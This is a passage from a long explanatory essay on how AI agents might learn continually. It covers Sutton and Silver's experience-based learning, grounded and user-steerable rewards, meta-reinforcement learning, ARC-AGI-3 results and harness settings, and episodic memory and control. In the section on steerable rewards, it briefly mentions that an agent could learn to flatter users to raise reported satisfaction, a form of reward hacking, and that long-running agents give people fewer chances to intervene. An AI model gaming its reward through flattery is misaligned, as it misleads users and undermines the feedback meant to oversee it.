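Since the states are text, predicting them is ordinary next-token prediction, and it changes the same weights that choose actions. On a flight-booking site, for example, the model learns what the page shows after someone enters an invalid date. It then trains on the expert's actions. In the other method, self-reflection, the model compares the expert's action with its own alternatives, writes an explanation of why the expert's was better, and then trains on the explanation and the action together.

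The tests covered several families of models and eight environments, including websites, software tools and long planning tasks. Both methods beat imitation alone throughout, and matched or beat it with half the expert data or less. In environments with automatic rewards, the models also went through reinforcement learning afterwards, and those that had first trained on consequences ended up substantially better than those that had only imitated.

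These results support Sutton's main point, since the useful signal came from the text that reward training usually masks out. But they don't support doing without human data. The models had already been pre-trained on human writing, they explored only single steps away from an expert's path, and they still trained on the expert's actions. They also learned only before being put to use, with no provision for learning to continue afterwards.

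The experiment also bears on Sutton's complaint to Patel that a language model is never surprised, since unexpected events leave it unchanged. Patel objected that a model trained on next-token prediction guesses what comes next and updates on the surprise. Sutton answered that the next token is what the model should say, which makes it an action, and that the model doesn't predict how the world will respond. But a language model can assign a probability to any text, including the registry's reply, and a low probability is a measurable kind of surprise. This surprise doesn't update the weights in normal use, but it does in implicit world modelling. So deployed models do lack the learning Sutton describes, but because of how developers train and run them rather than a limit of the network itself.

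### Four changes that Silver and Sutton want

In their April 2025 essay, Silver and Sutton call for four changes to the way AI systems learn. One is that agents should learn from long streams of experience, whereas today's assistants mostly have short conversations and carry little over from one to the next. A health agent, for example, would track a user's sleep, activity and diet through wearable devices for many months. It could then make recommendations that had no immediate benefit, or even a short-term downside, if they helped in the long run.

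Agents should also act on the world and observe it directly, for instance by running programs, operating a telescope or reading sensors, instead of only exchanging text with people. They should plan and reason from what they observe. Silver and Sutton argue that a system trained to imitate human thought inherits its errors. A model trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago in terms of Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond each of these explanations by running experiments, and a system that never tests its beliefs would not get beyond the ideas in its training data.

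The remaining change concerns rewards. Developers often reward a language model because a person judged its answer to be good before anyone acted on it. The model then can't discover a strategy that the judge doesn't appreciate. Silver and Sutton want grounded rewards, which come from what happens afterwards, as measured by resting heart rate, exam results or the strength of a new material. A person can also supply a grounded reward, for example by eating a cake and saying whether it tasted good, rather than by judging the recipe.

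No single measurement captures what a user wants, so they propose a reward that users can steer. A second neural network reads the agent's dealings with the user and with the environment, and combines the available signals into one number. One could write this as

r<sub>t</sub> = f<sub>φ</sub>(u<sub>t</sub>, e<sub>t</sub>)

where u is what the user has said or done, e is the set of measurements, and φ stands for the second network's weights. The agent learns to increase r, while the user's reported satisfaction adjusts φ. Suppose a user asks to get fitter, and the reward at first counts mainly steps. The agent recommends long walks late in the evening, the step count rises, and the user complains of being exhausted. The second network then gives more weight to sleep, and the agent's advice changes.

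Silver and Sutton expect this arrangement to catch badly chosen rewards early, though they admit that it gives no guarantee. It works best when users notice harm soon and report it. A user who feels tired after a week can say so, but one whose artery is narrowing over ten years cannot feel it and may be satisfied with the agent in the meantime. An agent could also learn to raise reported satisfaction by flattering users, which would be reward hacking at the upper level. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that people have fewer chances to intervene when agents pursue long-term goals on their own, and that agents may be harder to interpret if they stop reasoning in human terms.

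### A world too big to learn in advance

Sutton and Javed need a further argument for why learning must continue during use, because a developer could train all four parts thoroughly and then freeze them. Their argument is the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent in it. They point out that the world contains many other agents, and that no agent can hold a complete model of others as complex as itself. An agent's knowledge must therefore be approximate, and the best approximation depends on which part of the world the agent is in.

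An agent too limited to represent the whole world may need to keep learning even if the world never changes. Suppose the agent is learning the curve y = x² but can represent only a straight line. Near x = 1, its best line is y = 2x − 1. At x = 3, that line predicts 5 when the correct value is 9, and the best line near there is y = 6x − 9. The agent therefore has to change its line when it moves from 1 to 3, even though the curve stays the same. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2023) formalizes this idea by defining continual reinforcement learning as the setting in which all the best agents keep learning indefinitely.

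How much this matters depends on the size of the errors. An agent with room for a more flexible curve could fit y = x² over a wide range and would seldom need to change. The hypothesis implies that some error always remains, but that error may be too small to spoil the agent's work. Sutton has better evidence from how people learn at work. He told Patel that people become useful in a job by learning the peculiarities of their own clients and colleagues, which nobody could have put into a training set in advance.

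The Sequoia Capital interviewers suggested filling the gap with synthetic data (training data that a program generates) and pointed to self-driving cars that learned mostly in simulation. Javed replied that engineers had to repeatedly compare each simulation with real roads and repair it. He proposed that the agent instead learn its own simulator and correct it whenever a prediction fails. Sutton added that any simulated world is tiny compared with the real one. For example, he wanted to know what his interviewers were thinking about investing, and he could not learn that from synthetic data.

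The hypothesis leaves open where an agent should store new knowledge. It could keep a client's preferences, for example, in a file that it reads each morning. Javed accepts that context can hold some of what an agent learns, but thinks the weights must be able to change as well. He cites people who lose proprioception, the sense of where their limbs are. At first they cannot walk, but over two or three years they learn to walk again by watching their feet. A written note seems unlikely to teach them this.

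### Starting from human knowledge

Patel's main objection was that imitation gives reinforcement learning a starting point. If a model picks at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, its chance of producing one particular ten-token answer is one in 10<sup>50</sup>, so it would never earn a reward. A model trained on human writing may succeed once in a hundred attempts, and reinforcement learning can build on those successes. Patel later compared human data to fossil fuel, a necessary stage toward something better, in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025).

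Sutton replied to Patel that imitation cannot supply prior knowledge, because prior knowledge is an early guess at the truth, and a system that only imitates has no standard of truth to check its guesses against. This fairly describes pre-training alone. But adding a reward provides a standard, and the pre-trained model's guesses turn out to be a useful start. Sutton conceded that models trained to solve mathematics problems have a goal in some sense. He distinguished mathematics, which he considered closer to calculation, from the physical world, where an agent has to learn the consequences of its actions by experience.

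He also appealed to history in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which argued that general methods that use ever more computing eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. He told Patel that researchers could in principle start with human knowledge and add learning later, but that in practice they become attached to the knowledge and lose to those who did not. His favourite example is AlphaZero, which learned Go without any human games. But a Go program can play any number of games under exact rules, and running a company offers no such practice. Sutton has a better answer to the problem of starting from nothing. A digital agent would have to do it only once, because every later agent could begin as a copy of an experienced one.

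Patel thought it obvious that children imitate. Sutton answered "No, of course not", and said that infants wave their hands, move their eyes and see what happens. He claimed that psychologists do not recognize imitation as a basic process of animal learning, which many developmental psychologists would dispute. He argued more carefully that nobody shows a child which muscles to move. To illustrate this, Javed told Sequoia Capital that if he moved his mouth and tongue exactly as Sutton does to say "Paris", he would make a different sound.

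Both men can be right, because a child gets the target from other people, by hearing a word and wanting to produce it, and finds the movements by trial and error. Patel mentioned the seal hunters of the Arctic, who learn a long and dangerous procedure from their elders because no one could work it out alone. Sutton agreed, and called such learning a small addition to what people share with other animals. A language model's actions are tokens, and human text consists of the same tokens, so the model can copy the actions themselves. No infant can do that, so the facts about infants are little evidence about whether a model should learn by copying.

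### Oak Lab and Ineffable Intelligence

Sutton and Javed founded a company, Oak Lab, in July 2026 to build the kind of agent they describe. They had been at Keen Technologies, the AI firm of the game programmer John Carmack, and left to start the company. Sutton wrote in a post, quoted in BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*, that current deep learning methods "need not more tweaks, but fundamentally new ideas". The company wants its agents to learn from each moment of experience as it happens, without storing or replaying data. It eventually wants to build an agent with a trillion weights that learns and plans on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses. Javed told Sequoia Capital that this is impossible today because the memory alone would use more than 20 watts, but he thinks it could be feasible in five to ten years.

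The company's name comes from a design that Sutton presented in 2025. NeurIPS's *The Oak Architecture* describes an agent in which every part learns continually and which keeps creating its own abstractions in five steps. The publishing agent, for example, would first construct a feature, which is a property of situations worth noticing, such as having a valid access token. Second, it would set itself the subtask of getting a valid token, and third, it would learn a routine for doing so. Fourth, it would learn to predict what the routine leads to, and fifth, it would use the routine in planning. Its plan could then be "get a valid access token, then upload", which has two steps even if each takes many commands.

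Oak Lab's first research post, which The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack* summarizes, addresses a more basic problem. An agent that learns from everything it senses will encounter a lot of noise, like the time stamps in the registry's replies. Standard training methods attribute each error to all the weights, so the network gradually learns the noise. Sutton and Javed's alternative, NetworkIDBD, assigns credit selectively to signals that help predict something. In their tests, it picked out the real pattern when the standard method did not. They tested a learning rule, which is still a long way from an agent that can do a job.

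Silver left Google DeepMind in January 2026 to run his own company, Ineffable Intelligence, in London. In April it raised $1.1 billion at a $5 billion valuation, which Fortune (2026) called the largest seed investment ever in Europe. Sequoia Capital, one of its investors, writes in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that the company plans to build a "superlearner" that would discover everything from motor skills to scientific ideas through its own experience, without pre-training or imitation.

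This goes further than the 2025 essay, in which Silver and Sutton hoped to combine self-discovered knowledge with the breadth systems had gained from human data. It also goes further than Javed, who told Sequoia Capital that developers can do as much pre-training as they like, provided the model keeps learning afterwards. He doubts existing models could simply switch to his methods, because a network has to learn how to learn from the beginning. The investor describes Ineffable's agent as learning "in a world built to teach it", which sounds like a simulation. Sutton thinks any simulation leaves out nearly everything, and he and Silver wrote in 2025 that earlier agents of this kind never moved from simulation to open-ended problems in the real world.

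## The case that adapting in context is enough

Silver, Sutton and Javed want an agent's weights to keep changing for as long as it runs. The leading AI companies are betting that this may not be necessary. Patel describes the bet in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. A company trains a model with rewards on millions of checkable tasks in thousands of environments, and the model learns to work through an unfamiliar problem within one session. If the context is long enough, a session could hold everything a new employee picks up in the first six months, and the weights would not need to change.

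On this view, it matters little that models learn slowly in training. Patel estimates that they need about a million times as much experience as a person to reach the same skill. But the company pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions, and a user cares about how fast the model learns within a session.

### What Amodei expects from a million tokens

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, defended much of this position in a February 2026 interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He placed pre-training and reward training between human evolution and what a person learns on the spot. In-context learning, he said, falls between a person's long-term and short-term learning. A model can read a million tokens in one session, and he would need days or weeks to read that much. He thought that broad training and in-context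 learning together "may just be enough" to produce what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center".

Amodei also said he was not certain of this. Anthropic was also working on models that learn on the job, and he saw a good chance of success within a year or two. So he is not committed to fixed weights. He is much more confident in the weaker claim that AI can earn trillions of dollars whether or not anyone solves on-the-job learning.

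Patel wondered why companies pay for training environments that teach models to use Slack or a web browser if models learn so quickly in context. Amodei replied that the aim is for models to generalize from broad training, not to cover each skill. GPT-1, which OpenAI trained on a narrow collection of fiction, did poorly on other kinds of text. GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the web, and Amodei remembered a model of that period continuing a list of house sizes and prices with a rough linear regression. He expects reward training to broaden in the same way, from mathematics contests to programming and then to many other tasks.

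Patel's video editors spend months learning his taste and his audience's, and he asked Amodei when a model could do the same. He said language models did "a seven-out-of-ten job" of picking clips from a transcript, but he couldn't help them improve as he would an employee. Amodei answered that a capable model would study past edits, read what viewers wrote online, and question Patel and his staff. He added that programmers who use Anthropic's models seldom complain that the model hasn't worked at their company for a year.

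Patel suspected that programming is a special case, because the code is a written memory of the project. Amodei took this as support for his view, since a model that reads the code gets in minutes what a new programmer needs six months to learn. He is right about code, but whether the argument applies to other jobs depends on how much of what an employee learns is available to a model through reading or asking. An editor's sense of when a pause has gone on too long may exist only in the editor's head, although the old edits would contain a good deal of evidence about it.

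### A slow loop that builds a fast one

Amodei's claim requires an explanation of how changing weights could produce a system that then learns without changing them. Researchers have studied one such mechanism, meta-reinforcement learning, for about ten years. It has two loops. The outer loop is ordinary reinforcement learning, which changes the weights slowly over many tasks. The inner loop runs within one task, as the network's activity adapts to what that task requires.

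In a two-armed bandit, a game named after the slot machine, a player chooses between two levers. One pays out on 80% of pulls and the other on 20%, and the player gets ten pulls. Before each new set of ten, a coin toss decides which lever is the good one. A policy that does not adjust to the results of its pulls cannot average more than five payouts per set, because whichever lever it chooses is the bad one half the time.

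The outer loop applies the policy-gradient rule to the total payout over all ten pulls, for many thousands of sets. The policy also gets a longer input than before, since it now sees its earlier actions and their rewards:

π<sub>θ</sub>(a<sub>t</sub> | a<sub>1</sub>, r<sub>1</sub>, …, a<sub>t−1</sub>, r<sub>t−1</sub>)

Storing "pull the right lever" in the weights would gain nothing, because the good lever keeps changing. Only a procedure for using the results raises the average. The best procedure is quite simple. Let *k* be the number of results that favour the left lever (payouts on the left and misses on the right) minus the number that favour the right. Each result is four times as likely under one arrangement of the levers as under the other, so the probability that the left lever is the good one is

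P(left) = 4<sup>k</sup> / (1 + 4<sup>k</sup>)

and the player should pull whichever lever is more probable. Here is a possible set of ten in which the right lever is the good one and the first result is misleading:

| Pull | Lever | Result | *k* afterwards | P(left) afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left | Payout | 1 | 80% |
| 2 | Left | Miss | 0 | 50% |
| 3 | Left | Miss | −1 | 20% |
| 4 | Right | Payout | −2 | 6% |
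| 5 | Right | Payout | −3 | 1.5% |
| 6 | Right | Miss | −2 | 6% |
| 7 | Right | Payout | −3 | 1.5% |
| 8 | Right | Payout | −4 | 0.4% |
| 9 | Right | Payout | −5 | 0.1% |
| 10 | Right | Payout | −6 | 0.02% |

The network's behaviour changes at the fourth pull even though its weights stay fixed. Over many sets, a network that follows this procedure picks the good lever 50% of the time on its first pull, 80% on its second, 90% on its fourth and 98% on its tenth. It averages 7.2 payouts per set, compared with 8 for a player who knows the good lever from the start.

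Reward changes the weights in the outer loop, as usual, but in the inner loop it is part of the input, like the registry's error message. Adaptation is also far faster in the inner loop. With the step size of 0.1 from the earlier example, one payout would raise a policy-gradient learner's chance of pulling the same lever again from 50% to 52.5%, while the trained network's chance goes from 50% to 100%. The network can make this jump because it learned in training that there are only two possible arrangements.

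So reinforcement learning in the narrow sense can create a second kind of learning that happens without reward-driven changes to the weights. *RL²* by Duan and colleagues and *Learning to Reinforcement Learn* by Wang and colleagues at DeepMind, both from 2016, established the idea for neural networks. Both used recurrent networks, which pass a set of numbers called the hidden state from each step to the next. In *RL²*, the hidden state carries over between episodes of the same task and resets when a new task begins. Nobody programs a count like *k* into such a network, so training has to find something that does the same job.

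In 2022 Laskin and colleagues reached a similar result by imitation, in a method called Algorithm Distillation. They ran an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on many tasks and saved its entire history on each one, from the clumsy early episodes to the skilled late ones. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to predict the next action from the history so far. To predict well, the transformer had to predict that the actions would get better. On a new task, with its weights fixed, it improved from episode to episode and needed less experience than the algorithm it had learned from. This complicates Sutton's view of imitation, because it suggests that a network can pick up a way of learning if it copies a learner's whole history instead of only an expert's final behaviour.

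The bandit also helps explain why Amodei wants so many kinds of training task. If the right-hand lever had always been the good one, training would have stored that fact in the weights, and the network would not have learned how to find the good lever. A company that trains a model on a single copy of Slack risks the same outcome. We can't tell from the bandit how much variety a model needs to learn a procedure that works in a law office or a shop, so that has to be tested empirically.

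### Exploration has to pay

Learning within a task often requires exploration, which means trying something to learn about it rather than because it looks best. The bandit above doesn't require exploration because both levers are equally informative, so a greedy player, who always pulls the lever that currently looks best, does as well as anyone.

Suppose instead that the left lever is known to pay out 60% of the time, while the right one is equally likely to be an 80% lever or a 20% lever. The right lever pays out 50% of the time on average, so a greedy player always pulls the left one and expects six payouts in ten pulls. Another player tries the right lever once, stays with it after a payout and switches to the left after a miss. That first pull yields 0.1 fewer payouts on average than the left lever would. If it pays out, the right lever is probably the 80% one, and its expected rate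 rises to 68%. This happens half the time, so each later pull gains 0.04 payouts on average, and the expected total for ten pulls is 6.26. With three pulls or fewer, trying the right lever would lower the expected total.

Training therefore produces exploration only if the reward covers enough later attempts. Most reward training for language models scores each attempt separately, so a failed attempt that uncovers the cause of the problem counts only as a failure. Long tasks are a partial exception, because the agent can find something out early in an episode and use it before being scored, as the publishing agent does with the error message.

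The evidence that language models explore well without special training is weak. The experiments with rewards in the context, described at the start, suggested that models mostly copy earlier attempts. Kwon and colleagues also told the models to explore, to exploit what had worked, or to reason about the rewards, and changing the rewards still made little difference. *Reward Is Enough* found that responses improved even when the model scored them itself. Those scores contain no new information from the environment, so the improvement must come from an ability the model already had, perhaps judging answers better than it writes them.

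Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, tried to remove this weakness through training. They had Qwen3-4B, a small open model with 4 billion weights, play two puzzle games, Sokoban and MineSweeper, and shop on a simulated website. Standard reward training greatly improved the model's first attempt at a task but did little for later ones. With one standard method, it solved 48.8% of MineSweeper boards at the first attempt and only 51.6% within three. The training also narrowed the range of moves the model tried.

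Their method, LaMer, trains on a sequence of up to three attempts at the same task, which ends at the first success. After each failure the model writes a reflection on what went wrong, and the next attempt has both the record and the reflection in its context. An action then gets credit for rewards in later attempts too:

G<sub>t</sub><sup>(n)</sup> = g<sub>t</sub><sup>(n)</sup> + Σ<sub>m&gt;n</sub> γ<sup>m−n</sup> g<sub>0</sub><sup>(m)</sup>

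Here g<sub>t</sub><sup>(n)</sup> is the reward still to come in attempt *n* after step *t*, and g<sub>0</sub><sup>(m)</sup> is the total reward in a later attempt *m*. The factor γ, which Jiang and colleagues set at 0.6, makes later attempts count for less. Suppose the publishing agent fails twice and then succeeds, with a reward of 1. The actions in its second attempt get credit of 0.6, and those in its first get 0.36. If γ were 0, the failed attempts would get no credit, however much the agent had learned from them. The method also trains the reflections, using the reward of the attempt that follows.

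LaMer beat standard reward training by 11 percentage points on Sokoban, 14 on MineSweeper and 19 on the shopping site. Both methods used 24 attempts per task for each update, which made the comparison fair in one important respect. LaMer also kept more of the original model's variety and did better on harder versions of the tasks and on unfamiliar tasks. Weak exploration therefore seems to result from how developers score attempts, which they can change. However, each new attempt in the experiment started from exactly the same position, and real work often doesn't allow that kind of restart, for example after a negotiator has offended a client.

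### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, comes close to measuring how well an agent adapts in context. It puts the agent into a simple turn-based game without telling it the rules or the goal. The agent has to find out what its actions do, guess what counts as winning and then win. The score compares the agent's action count with that of people. Each action is a small piece of experience, so the test measures sample efficiency within a session fairly directly.

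At first, results on ARC-AGI-3 looked very bad for the view that adapting in context is enough. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%, and the company was puzzled that a model that had solved open problems in mathematics could do so badly at puzzle games.

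OpenAI found much of the answer in the harness, the software that shows the model each screen and passes its moves back to the game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see only its past moves and some brief notes, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the record once it passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the cut-off with compaction, in which the model summarizes a long context and continues from the summary. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much output.

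The weights and the games were the same in both runs, so the difference came from what stayed in the context. This is strong evidence that the model was learning the games in context. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, and it chose the settings its own models train with. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that a standard setup without any one company's features keeps the comparison fair. ARC Prize has since begun to report results both ways.

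The next generation of models nearly settled whether adapting in context is enough for these games. In September, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize) reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with a "provider adapter" that preserves reasoning and uses compaction. By late November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed four more models, all above 97% except GPT-6.1 Sol at 96.4%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives standard-harness scores for three of them.

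| Model | Standard harness | Highest listed score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and on average about half as many. The people were roughly 500 members of the public whom ARC Prize had not selected for skill at puzzles. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than machines even after machines could finish the games, and says this did not happen. However, the run used more than $17,000 worth of computing, whereas ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game.

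Astra's notes show something of how it learned. It recorded the positions of objects, the lengths of movable parts and the order of planned steps in a compact algebraic shorthand that it made up as it went along. In a separate setup where it could run code, it wrote programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it started with a program for finding routes, then added others for combat and moving patrols, and another to check its predictions against what happened on the screen.

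Sutton says language models lack a world model that they correct when its predictions fail. Astra built one in text and code while its weights stayed fixed, although without its notes it would have to build it again the next time it played.

The ability also appears in models from outside the largest companies. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that ran an open model on a single graphics card for nine hours without internet access. Its agents tested guesses about a game with short runs of actions, then recorded confirmed rules and rejected guesses in files for later use. The system scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard without training any weights on the test games. Other models are still very bad at this. According to ARC Prize, Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scores 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test made of static puzzles,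 but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC-AGI-3 is apparently harder because the model has to act to find information that the earlier puzzles show from the start.

It is unclear how far the success extends beyond puzzle games. ARC Prize notes that its games have fixed rules, definite goals and a narrow format, and don't represent the open-endedness of the real world. We also can't tell from the scores how much the companies trained on similar games. If they trained heavily on them, the results would still be a very good example of meta-reinforcement learning, but weaker evidence that a model can learn an unfamiliar job.

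### Six months in one context

A game of ARC-AGI-3 is short, but the bet depends on contexts that can hold months of work. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, a forum essay that favours the bet, gives the illustrative example of ten tasks a day at 500,000 tokens each. That adds up to 5 million tokens a day, or about 600 million over six months of working days, compared with a context of one million. The essay predicts that models will write short notes and longer documentation for their successors instead of keeping everything in context, and argues that this can replace changes to the weights for most practical purposes.

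An hour of video takes about a million tokens, by an estimate in Patel's essay, so the raw footage of a three-hour interview would overflow the context before an AI editor had made a cut. A transcript is far smaller, but it leaves out things an editor needs, such as the moment when Amodei scratched his head, which was his example of something to edit out.

Amodei told Patel that nothing prevents much longer contexts from working, and that the obstacles are engineering problems in training models at those lengths and in storing the context during use. Patel pointed out that context lengths grew from about 2,000 tokens to 128,000 between 2020 and 2023, then stayed in roughly the same range for about two years. He also said that people notice models getting worse as a context fills up. Amodei said this can happen when a company trains a model at one length and offers it to users at a longer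 one. OpenAI also says that a fuller context can slightly impair performance, and gives this as one of its reasons for using compaction. But compaction requires a model to decide what to leave out of a summary before it knows what it will need.

Patel later extended Amodei's remark, while admitting that he might be reading too much into it. He asked why training on office tasks should carry over to building a business from nothing if skill at short lengths doesn't carry over to longer ones. The inference is shaky, because a network may fail at unfamiliar lengths for narrow technical reasons, in which case longer training examples would fix the problem without any new idea. Still, the bet requires generalization across both length and subject, and the observed decline is a reason to doubt that this happens automatically.

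Longer training examples are also hard to get. The outer loop needs tasks that many copies of the agent can attempt from the same starting point, which Patel calls "grindable" tasks. He thinks this is why AI made slower progress at using ordinary websites than at programming, even though it is easy to check whether an order went through. A thousand agents can each work on an identical copy of some code, but Amazon would block a thousand agents practising at its checkout. Developers can build replicas of websites, but they cannot replicate a court case or an election campaign, and the result of either may take months or years to arrive. To learn in context in such settings, a model has to transfer the ability from tasks that a company could repeat.

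An agent loses what it learned in context when the session ends. This did no harm in the bandit, where each new set of ten pulls began again at 50%, because the levers had been reshuffled. But a company's customers and software stay mostly the same from one week to the next, so an agent that starts afresh loses useful knowledge. Patel considers this a great waste, because models' mistakes and the way companies really operate become apparent only when the models are in use.

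In *Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents*, Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues (2026) accept that models should adapt quickly through context, but they think relying on context alone becomes too computationally demanding and leaves the underlying model unable to follow deep changes in its surroundings. They propose adding a long-term store beside the model and occasionally updating the weights with some of the store's contents.

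## The case that recall of particular events is missing

Most of what an agent has done lies outside its context at any given moment. Some researchers think current AI systems lack a good form of episodic recall, which means retrieving the record of a particular past event when it is relevant and using it to act. A driver needs episodic recall to find the car she parked this morning, since knowing where she usually parks isn't enough. *Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) makes this case for neural networks, starting from old experiments with rats.

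### Food that the rats had ignored

Rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty ignored the food and water in a maze. When experimenters later put them back hungry or thirsty, the rats ran to the right places. Hugh Blodgett introduced the idea of latent learning in 1929 to describe this kind of behaviour, and Edward Tolman developed it in 1948. Latent learning means learning something irrelevant to the current task that may be useful for a different one later.

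Training on reward alone would not have taught the rat to go to the food, because the rat had just eaten and reaching the food brought no reward. Likewise, it would not have taught the publishing agent anything from the registry's notice that it would stop accepting large files in March.

But the rats need not have recalled any particular walk through the maze. Tolman credited them with a "cognitive map", which is more like a world model than a record of particular events. The kind of agent Sutton wants would also learn the layout of a maze without reward, and could plan a route to the food once food became its goal.

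Evidence from brain damage doesn't settle which explanation is right. People need the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, to form new memories of events. In 1968 Kimble and Greene reported that rats with hippocampal damage showed no latent learning, but in 1982 Kimble and other colleagues reported that such rats did show some. Studies of people with amnesia have also had mixed results. Lampinen and colleagues therefore suggest only that episodic memory contributes to some forms of latent learning.

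### Why a brain might need two memories

In 1995, James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed the theory of complementary learning systems to explain why a brain that can learn general patterns would also keep records of single events. Dharshan Kumaran, Demis Hassabis and McClelland updated the theory in 2016. According to the theory, the hippocampus quickly stores individual experiences, while the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, slowly learns what many experiences have in common.

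The neocortex has to learn slowly because it stores many facts in the same connections. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* gives the example of penguins, which are birds that cannot fly. A network that has learned that birds fly, and then trains only on penguins, may start to make mistakes about robins. According to the theory, the hippocampus prevents this by storing the fact about penguins at once and replaying it later, mixed with older experiences, so that the neocortex can learn the exception without losing the rule.

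Sutton and Javed's company, Oak Lab, plans to do without replay.

Replay uses stored events to train the slow system. An agent could instead use a stored event directly to decide what to do. In *Hippocampal Contributions to Control* (2007), Lengyel and Dayan called this strategy episodic control and asked when it would be sensible, given that acting on one event seems wasteful when the agent could use statistics from all of them.

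Lengyel and Dayan answered that good statistics are hard to use. An agent with a model of the world has to search a branching tree of actions and consequences to find the best plan. The search strains the agent's working memory, so it approximates and makes errors, which they represented as random noise in the estimated value of each action. If the estimates for two actions are 5 and 1, a small error does no harm. After only a little experience, though, the estimates may be 3.1 and 3.0, and the same error can easily reverse the choice.

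An episodic controller avoids the search. Whenever it gets a larger reward than expected, it stores the sequence of situations and actions that led to it. When it next encounters any situation in a stored sequence, it repeats what it did before, following the best sequence if there are several. In simulated decision trees, this strategy beat the noisy planner when both had little experience, and its lead lasted longer in trees with more branches. But more experience barely improved it, so the planner eventually overtook it.

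How far episodic control outperforms planning depends on how much noise there is in the planner, which Lengyel and Dayan set by hand. Without noise, their planner was the best possible. A machine that can run a much larger search than a person therefore has less need of episodic control to make up for noisy planning. However, they also found that even a little noise ruins planning in complicated environments.

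They also gave reasons that don't depend on noise. A bird that hides food is better off remembering the exact place than searching everywhere it tends to hide things. Someone playing against an opponent with odd habits can benefit from remembering exactly what the opponent did. In both cases the useful fact is specific to one past event, and averaging over many events would obscure it.

### One walk down a corridor

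Google DeepMind researchers turned episodic control into a working program. Blundell, Uria and colleagues (2016), in *Model-Free Episodic Control*, gave their agent a table with an entry for every action it had tried in every situation. At the end of each episode, the agent works backwards and updates the entries:

Q(s<sub>t</sub>, a<sub>t</sub>) ← R<sub>t</sub>, if the table has no entry yet

Q(s<sub>t</sub>, a<sub>t</sub>) ← max{Q(s<sub>t</sub>, a<sub>t</sub>), R<sub>t</sub>}, otherwise

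R<sub>t</sub> is the return, the total reward that followed the action. Each entry holds the best return the agent has had after that action, and the agent nearly always picks the action with the highest entry.

Suppose an agent walks down a corridor in five steps and gets a reward of 1 at the end. The simplest form of Sutton's temporal-difference learning moves each estimate towards the one for the following position. With a learning rate of 0.5, all estimates starting at 0 and no discounting of later rewards, the values develop like this:

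| | Start | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 | Position 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step learning, trial 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Trial 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Trial 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Trial 4 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| Trial 5 | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| Table of best returns, trial 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The reward takes five trials to affect the estimate at the start, which doesn't reach 0.5 until the ninth. The table of best returns has the right value everywhere after one walk.

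The comparison is a little unfair to slow learners. With the same learning rate of 0.5, a method that uses the full return would move all five estimates to 0.5 on the first trial. GRPO likewise credits every step of a successful attempt at once. Even one-step learning would move the estimate at the start to 0.03 on the first trial if it made its five updates in reverse order. Blundell and colleagues point out that something similar happens in the rat hippocampus after a reward, when cells that mark places along the route fire again in reverse order.

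Other methods can also pass credit back quickly. The episodic table's advantage is that a single event can set an entry to its final value without changing any other entry. Making such a large change to a neural network's shared weights would also change what the network does in many other situations, which is the same problem as in the penguin example.

A more serious weakness, which Blundell and colleagues acknowledge, is that an entry in the table can never go down, so the agent can't learn that a high return was luck. Suppose one lever always pays 0.5 and another pays 1 on a tenth of pulls and nothing otherwise. Once the second lever has paid out, its entry stays at 1, and the agent will keep choosing it even though it pays only 0.1 on average. Blundell and colleagues tried storing the latest return instead of the best one, but this did worse in preliminary experiments, which used games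 where the same action in the same situation always has the same result.

In five Atari video games, their agent learned faster at first than the standard methods of the time, though some of those methods later overtook it in two of the games. A table suits these games because the same situations recur. Depending on the game, 10% to 60% of the situations the agent encountered exactly matched one it had already stored.

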